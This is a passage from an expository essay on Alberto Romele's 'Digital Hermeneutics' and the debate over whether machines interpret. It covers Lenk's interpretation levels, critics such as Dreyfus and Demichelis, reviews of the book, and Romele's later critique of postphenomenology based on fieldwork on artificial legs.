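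Even if Romele is right that humans only recombine, it doesn't follow that machines interpret. In the gallery, Alice and Arturo interpreted what the artist had recombined. Alice took the meteorite to stand for something, and she might change her mind if Arturo showed her a photograph of the fallen Pope. A program that designed the sculpture by mixing museum photographs would match the artist without doing anything that Alice did. Romele connects the two activities by saying that imagining, like interpreting, means giving a certain order to the reality in front of us. By that definition, a machine that sorts coins by size interprets them. The bricoleur argument works against people who say machines can't interpret because only humans create from nothing, but it leaves open what interpretation requires besides putting things in order.

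### Two scales of machine interpretation

Romele uses two numbered scales that measure different things. The one on pages 138 and 139, as Evink reports it, describes who interprets. At level zero, only humans do. At level one, humans and machines produce an interpretation together, as when a radiologist reads a scan that software has sharpened. At level two, which Romele thinks still mostly lies in the future, some machines would have interpretive agency of their own. He models these levels on philosophers' attitudes to nature, which they have seen as closed to interpretation, as something onto which humans project meaning, and finally as something that interprets.

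The other scale, from the German philosopher Hans Lenk, classifies kinds of interpretation. *Towards a Methodological Scheme-Interpretation* (Lenk, 2018) starts from Kant's schemas, as Romele does, but uses "schema" for any pattern, inborn or learned, that people apply when they perceive, act or think. For Lenk, to interpret is to activate such a pattern. He distinguishes six levels, which the table illustrates with invented examples of someone looking at a photograph of a funeral.

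| Level | Kind of interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IS1 | Primary, practically unchangeable | Seeing light against dark |
| IS2 | Habitual recognition of patterns, before language | Picking out the faces |
| IS3 | Concepts handed down by a culture, without words (IS3a) or in words (IS3b) | Taking black clothes as mourning; calling the event a "funeral" |
| IS4 | Conscious classification | Filing the picture under "family" |
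| IS5 | Explaining, understanding and justifying | Arguing from the seating that two brothers had quarrelled |
| IS6 | Interpreting interpretations and their methods | Asking whether seating is good evidence of a quarrel |

In *Digital Hermeneutics as Hermeneutics of the Self*, Romele proposes asking whether machines have reached each level, could soon reach it or must leave it to humans. He adds that some digital interpretation may have little in common with human ways of coping with the world. Evink reports a similar list from page 143 of the book, where Romele judges that the more complex a level is, the less people can attribute it to machines. In his view, machines already sorted things into established categories more efficiently than people did, but couldn't yet beat them at recognising patterns. That 2019 judgement has dated, since Razeghi, writing in September 2026, takes for granted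 that language models can retrieve and recombine patterns across large bodies of text.

Even in 2019, machines were not advancing through the levels of Lenk's scale in order. Romele put them ahead of people at classification (IS4) but behind at patterns (IS2). Lenk also describes IS4 as conscious. A program that files photographs correctly has matched the result of human classification, but whether it has reached IS4 is disputed.

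In the 2022 article, Romele reasons that if imagining means creating from nothing, humans can't do it either. If it means recombining, humans can do it, at least in some cases, and certain machines may be able to as well. He concludes that whether machines can imagine has to remain undetermined, partly because people's understanding and practice of imagination change as the machines do.

### Bodies, meanings and feelings

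In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers lack what understanding requires. A hungry man who walks into a kitchen notices the bread and hardly sees the clock, because his needs and purposes affect what he notices before he thinks about it. Dreyfus wrote that a computer can deal only with objects that someone has already defined for it. He was criticizing programs that followed explicit rules. When research on neural networks revived in the 1980s, he and his brother Stuart thought the networks more promising because they worked without a theory of the world, but pointed out that these systems still had no bodies, needs or emotions.

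Romele and colleagues answer with a question the Dreyfus brothers had themselves raised, which is whether a network that makes an association its designers did not expect has failed to generalise or has generalised differently. They ask whether such an association might be an interpretation, though no longer a human one. Answering this requires a way to tell a strange interpretation from a mistake. Suppose a program is meant to separate genuine Rembrandts from copies but instead groups the pictures by the colour of the museum wall behind them. Few people would call that unexpected grouping a new interpretation of Rembrandt. The question also does not address Dreyfus's main point, which is that nothing matters to the program.

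In *Hermeneutical complexity in the face of computation*, Bachimont objects that a computer's symbols, unlike the signs in a text, mean nothing. A computer calculates without regard to interpretation, so it can only approximate and simulate interpreting. The objection is awkward for Romele because he relies on Bachimont's work when he says that computers manipulate signs without regard to meaning. But it is incomplete, since single nerve cells don't respond to meanings either, and people understand with brains made of them. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) argues the opposite view, that AI models are "fundamentally interpretive" because they produce texts and images so flexibly. It recommends repeating tests over time, including people in them, and measuring cultural context as well as a model's output.

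Demichelis (2024), in *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI*, takes a middle position and cites Romele's book. He accepts that chatbots interpret requests in ordinary language but denies that they understand anything. A pupil may recite a lesson perfectly without ever feeling it make sense. Demichelis thinks that this feeling opens up new connections and that computers can't have it, so their imagination will always be an impoverished "e-magination". He uses Romele's word to dispute Romele's claim that digital imagination is overtaking human imagination. The feeling is a poor test of understanding by itself, because people often have it when they are wrong. A teacher who doubted that the pupil understood would set a new problem, which a machine can also attempt.

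### Who answers for an interpretation?

In *Rethinking AI hermeneutics*, a chapter in press for a Routledge handbook, Tron Gianet and Lupetti agree that AI systems frame the world by classifying, ranking and correlating. They deny that the results are new interpretations, because the systems repeat and amplify patterns from historical data in pursuit of goals set by humans. In their abstract, they don't name Romele but reject "a form of non-anthropocentric hermeneutics", a possibility he and his co-authors raised in 2018.

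Romele's bricoleur argument is a fair reply to the point about repetition, since people also work with inherited patterns. But he says that individuals sometimes transform the habits of interpretation they inherit, so a critic could ask whether machines ever do that. Tron Gianet and Lupetti also argue that calling AI an autonomous interpreter hides the people who designed it and the political and economic aims behind their decisions. For example, a bank may say that its system "read" an applicant as a bad risk, when its own staff chose the data and the cut-off score. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "interpreter", but it doesn't show that the word is wrong, because a newspaper is responsible for what it prints even though its reporters interpret.

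Razeghi places responsibility on the people who use the output. Razeghi describes what a language model produces as "candidate readings" and reserves understanding for humans, who live in a history and can answer for their judgements. If a judge asks a model what a clause in a contract means, the judge has to check the reply against the text and other defensible readings. Razeghi recommends that institutions record which interpretations they considered, the assumptions behind each one and who made the decision. The record is necessary because users who see fluent answers every day tend to check them less and less, until their oversight exists only in name.

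## How was the book received, and what has Romele changed since?

Evink and D'Alessandris both recommended *Digital Hermeneutics* but wanted more detail. Romele has since supplied some of that detail, but he has also turned against postphenomenology, the school he had relied on to correct Ricoeur.

### The reviews

In his 2020 review for *Phenomenological Reviews*, Evink calls the book a "must-read" for anyone interested in hermeneutic philosophy and the digital. He welcomes it partly because hermeneutic philosophers had written so little about digital media. He compares Romele's style to Ricoeur's, because Romele develops his ideas by discussing many other theorists and his conclusions read more like new chapters than summaries. Evink means the comparison kindly, but this style must make it hard to look up what Romele himself thinks.

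Evink finds Romele's proposal to combine digital and older methods promising and would have liked to see it developed further, though he accepts that this was beyond the book's scope. The 2018 study of Twitter research only partly fills this gap, because it diagnoses other people's methods without demonstrating a new one. Evink adds that readers trained in hermeneutics won't find the criticism of Floridi very surprising. He disagrees most with the analogy between plots and algorithms.

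D'Alessandris, writing in *Ricœur Studies* the same year, thinks the book's main merit is its middle position, which she compares to Aristotle's "golden mean". On her reading, Romele neither demonises nor exalts the digital, and neither gives up on human freedom nor glorifies it. This describes Part I well but Part II less well, because Romele's claim there that digital imagination is overtaking human imagination is not a moderate view.

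She doubts that Romele fully reaches his goal of showing how the real and the virtual affect each other while remaining distinct, and thinks much remains to be said about particular technologies. She also suggests combining his approach with the "carnal hermeneutics" of the philosopher Richard Kearney, who treats the body as an interpreter and sensations as ways of reading the world. Her example is Google Glass, a small computer worn like glasses, which people have described as an extension of the body. She asks whether its wearer interprets the world in a bodily way. Romele's later fieldwork on artificial legs is relevant to her question and counts against the idea that a device can simply become part of the body.

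Two more reviews appeared, one by Wessel Reijers (2020) in *AI & Society* in June 2020 and one in Italian by Michele Bonazzi (2024) in April 2024. Reijers soon became Romele's collaborator, and Reijers, Romele and Coeckelbergh (2021) edited the collection *Interpreting Technology*.

Evink and D'Alessandris wrote for specialist journals, one in phenomenology and the other in Ricoeur studies. Their approval shows that Romele persuaded readers who already cared about hermeneutics, but it gives little indication of whether a sociologist or a computer scientist would find the book useful.

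### Quoting the book and arguing with it

Prayer Elmo Raj (2024) quotes the book repeatedly in a chapter also called *Digital hermeneutics*. Raj takes from Romele the criticism of Ricoeur's narrative identity, the account of distanciation and an example about information. In the example, a machine that always gives the same answer provides its user with no information until it stops answering and the user learns that it has broken. On distanciation, Raj quotes Romele's view that the digital, however much it aspires to be the world, still needs the world "as its interlocutor".

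Raj uses these passages to support an exposition that owes more to Ihde, and doesn't test their claims. Raj quotes Romele as objecting to Ricoeur's "mono-linearity and mono-ideality". The second word should almost certainly be "mono-mediality", since the objection is that Ricoeur's stories keep to one medium, and Romele uses the Italian equivalent in his 2022 article. Romele is also missing from the list of works cited. Raj ends by calling the resemblance between computers and humans an illusion. This contradicts the second half of Romele's book, but Raj doesn't answer the arguments there.

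Demichelis, by contrast, disputes Romele's claims for digital imagination directly.

Other scholars have applied hermeneutics to digital culture without asking whether machines interpret. In *Digital Culture and the Hermeneutic Tradition*, van de Ven and Chateau study how people decide which sources and voices to trust. They say hermeneutics has moved from universities into everyday online practices, and propose a "scaled reading" of these practices that combines different tools and techniques. For example, a researcher might use software to find patterns in thousands of forum posts and then read a few closely. This approach is closer to the advanced method Evink wanted than anything in Part II of Romele's book.

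### A field or a family resemblance?

In a 2018 article, Romele and colleagues wrote that interest in digital hermeneutics had not yet led to a unitary approach or even a shared debate. In their *Editors' Introduction* to a special issue of *Critical Hermeneutics*, Possati and Romele (2020) called the role of digital hermeneutics "marginal" and said it was not yet a research programme. They took the term "research programme" from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who meant a series of theories with a common core that researchers protect while revising the rest.

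The special issue shows how loosely connected the work was. Possati compares software with Kant's judgement of taste, two contributors analyse the video game *That Dragon, Cancer*, and another applies Ricoeur's triple mimesis to museum curators. To orient readers, the editors borrow an example from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, in which an acquaintance lifts his hat in the street. An observer first sees shapes and colours changing, then recognises a greeting because he knows the custom, and may finally see in the gesture the outlook of a whole period. Possati and Romele suggest studying a digital device in the same three ways: how it mediates between people and the world, the social conditions in which people make and use it, and the worldview it belongs to. They admit that no article in the issue dealt explicitly with worldviews.

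Romele, Reijers and Coeckelbergh (2021) then subtitled the introduction to their collection "A Research Program", though the program was for the hermeneutic philosophy of technology in general. In 2022, Romele suggested that digital hermeneutics might best be "a vast research programme" that maps many approaches to the digital. This is more modest than a research programme in Lakatos's sense, because a map of different approaches needs no common core.

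### The self and culture

In the same 2022 article, Romele lists five senses of digital hermeneutics. Three come from the book: the deconstructive, the epistemological and the ontological. The fourth concerns the self and develops the Finale's account of digital habitus. Romele now speaks of a "dark Bourdieu". Bourdieu described how society shapes people's tastes partly to help them free themselves, whereas Romele thinks digital systems use similar knowledge to keep existing distinctions and exclusions in place. He grants that their groupings are much finer than the social classes Bourdieu described in the 1960s. He doesn't think this makes anyone freer, since the systems still reduce people to their expected behaviour and can adjust as it changes.

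The fifth sense concerns culture, and here Romele draws on Panofsky, one of Bourdieu's sources. Panofsky argued that medieval theology, Gothic cathedrals and even forms of writing shared one habit of mind, and Bourdieu translated him into French in 1967. Romele sees a comparable habit today in the tendency to understand everything as data. One of his examples is a style in architecture and design in which objects are made of visible three-dimensional pixels.

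He also studies the stock pictures that newspapers and companies buy to illustrate articles about AI. Many show a half-robot female body, lines of code floating in space, or Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robot's hand in place of a human one. Possati and Romele say that such pictures show little about AI but a good deal about how people cope with a technology they can't see into. Romele's next book, *Digital Habitus: A Critique of the Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is about what scholars call imaginaries, the shared pictures, hopes and fears that surround a technology. In 2020 he mainly asked what machines do with data about people, but he now also studies what people imagine about the machines.

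In the 2024 chapter, Romele describes a study of how eight newspapers in four European countries used the phrase "AI ethics". Institutions used it to discuss norms, academics to criticise the technology, and businesses to present ethics as a problem with a technical solution. Romele concludes that "AI ethics" is a floating signifier, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's name for a term that rival groups can fill with their own aims. This is plausible, but he also says that his analysis demonstrates that such conditions significantly affect the AI systems that will be put into use, and a study of newspapers can't establish that. He would need to find a decision in a company or ministry that depended on one meaning of the phrase.

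### Artificial legs and "materialist idealism"

The turn to culture led Romele to attack postphenomenology. Ihde had given the school two programs. Program 1 studies the relations between a person, a device and the world, and program 2 studies how the use of a technology varies between cultures. In the 1930s, for example, Australians looking for gold in the New Guinea highlands left oval sardine cans behind, and the New Guineans made them the centrepieces of elaborate headdresses.

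Romele argues that Ihde's followers have worked almost entirely on program 1. He calls their position "materialist idealism". Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, had asked philosophers to suspend their everyday beliefs about the world to attend to how things appear. According to Romele, postphenomenologists suspend judgement about every influence except technology. They leave out symbols, customs and social relations, although these often shape what a device does for its user.

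His main evidence comes from fieldwork at a centre for lower-limb prostheses. Postphenomenologists had added a "cyborg relation" to Ihde's list, for cases in which technology merges with the body. Romele found no such merging. An artificial leg has a rigid frame with a plastic or laminated socket inside it. A soft liner goes between the socket and the remaining part of the leg, and many wearers add socks of different thicknesses because the limb changes size. Sweat collects in the gaps. Wearers have to clean or change the liner at least three times a day to avoid dermatitis, and they can hardly overlook the prosthesis while doing so.

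Romele also found that patients and staff, including some who seemed down-to-earth, held early forms of posthumanist and transhumanist ideas, in which humans and machines merge. He concludes that only symbolic, social and cultural means can bridge the gap between body and prosthesis. The cyborg is therefore real as a cultural image, and philosophers who describe a "cyborg relation" as a fact about the device have unknowingly adopted that image.

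The first observation is convincing evidence against complete fusion. It doesn't show that wearers are always aware of the leg, since a woman who changes her liner at noon may forget about the leg until evening. The second supports less than Romele concludes from it. He found these ideas at the centre, but that doesn't prove that they make the leg feel like part of the body, let alone that nothing else could. Practice might do it. Comparing patients who hold such ideas with patients who don't, after the same amount of training, would help settle the question.

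The charge closely resembles the "idealism of matter" he had found in Ricoeur. Romele objects that Ricoeur let written texts stand for all other kinds of mediation, and that Ihde's followers have done the same with devices. In 2020 he used Ihde's work on devices to correct Ricoeur's focus on texts, and by 2024 he was using the hermeneutic study of symbols to correct Ihde's school. The second charge is harder to prove, because a philosopher who sets culture aside while studying a device can return to culture afterwards, whereas Ricoeur's model could distort things that are not texts.

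Romele would not accept this defence, because he calls postphenomenology a failed project, not an unfinished one. He compares it to a lintel, the beam over a doorway, resting on a single pillar. He thinks program 1 alone gives a wrong account of what a technological object is. Ihde wrote that bodily perception always takes place within a cultural setting, so Romele mainly disagrees with Ihde's successors.

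"Failed" still seems too strong. Romele accepts that researchers can treat a technology as if it depended on one condition, provided they know this is a fiction. A study of how pilots read an altimeter could then be correct within its limits. He also concedes that postphenomenologists have recently brought in more symbols, values and culture, though he says they haven't reformed their theory. He already knew of one case. In 2020, he and Possati cited Blond and Schiølin, who used Ihde's ideas about culture to study the move of a South Korean robot called Silbot to a Danish rehabilitation centre.

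Romele's view of postphenomenology has also shifted. In 2020 he and Possati placed it at the first of their three levels, the study of devices, and said that most of its current members neglected culture. In the 2022 article, he placed it at the second level, with theories of how technology is involved in society. The 2024 chapter returns to the earlier, harsher judgement.

### Designers and the handbook

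In the 2024 chapter, Romele also changes the emphasis of his account of machines. In the book he wrote of digital imagination taking an autonomous path. He now warns against separating technologies too readily from their creators' intentions, and he mentions generative AI as encouraging this. He thinks there are many "success stories" in which designers build their intentions into a product and hide the traces, as a good novelist does. He doesn't withdraw the earlier claim, but he has moved closer to critics who say that talk of machine interpreters hides the people responsible.

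Two of those critics, Tron Gianet and Lupetti, are contributing to the *Routledge Handbook of Digital Hermeneutics*, which Romele is editing with Dario Rodighiero and Pauldin Lawrence. The handbook appears to be unpublished so far, and the repository of the Polytechnic University of Turin lists it as in press. Tron Gianet and Lupetti call the question of whether only humans interpret "an open discussion in digital hermeneutics", so the field now has the kind of shared debate that Romele and his co-authors found lacking in 2018.
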